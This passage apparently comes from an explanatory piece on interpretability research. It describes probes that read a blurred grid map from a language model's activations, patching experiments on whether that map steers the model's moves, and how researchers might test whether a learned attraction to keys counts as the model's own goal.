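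Probes recovered a blurred map of the grid from the model's activations. The researchers used this map to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the goal and the model's position had been where the probe placed them. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal. The model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded one, so the probe probably missed some of the model's information about the grid. But the method addresses a weakness of judging goals by success, since a person with the wrong address may fail to reach a house they are trying to find.

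Arghal and colleagues could read the map but could not easily use it to steer the model. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid. So the evidence that this language model's inner map guides its moves is weaker than the evidence about plans in the Sokoban agent, even though the language model can do much more.

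The useless key may be a better place to look for a goal of the model's own than the goal square, which the model pursued because the prompt included an instruction to reach it. A goal that comes from the prompt lasts only as long as the conversation, like a gate number that a user has mentioned. If the attraction to keys came from training, it is stored in the weights and has no effect until a key appears. To show that this attraction is more than a tendency, researchers would need to find an inner state that marks the key as something to reach, then show that editing that state removes the attraction without making the model worse at finding keys when it needs them.
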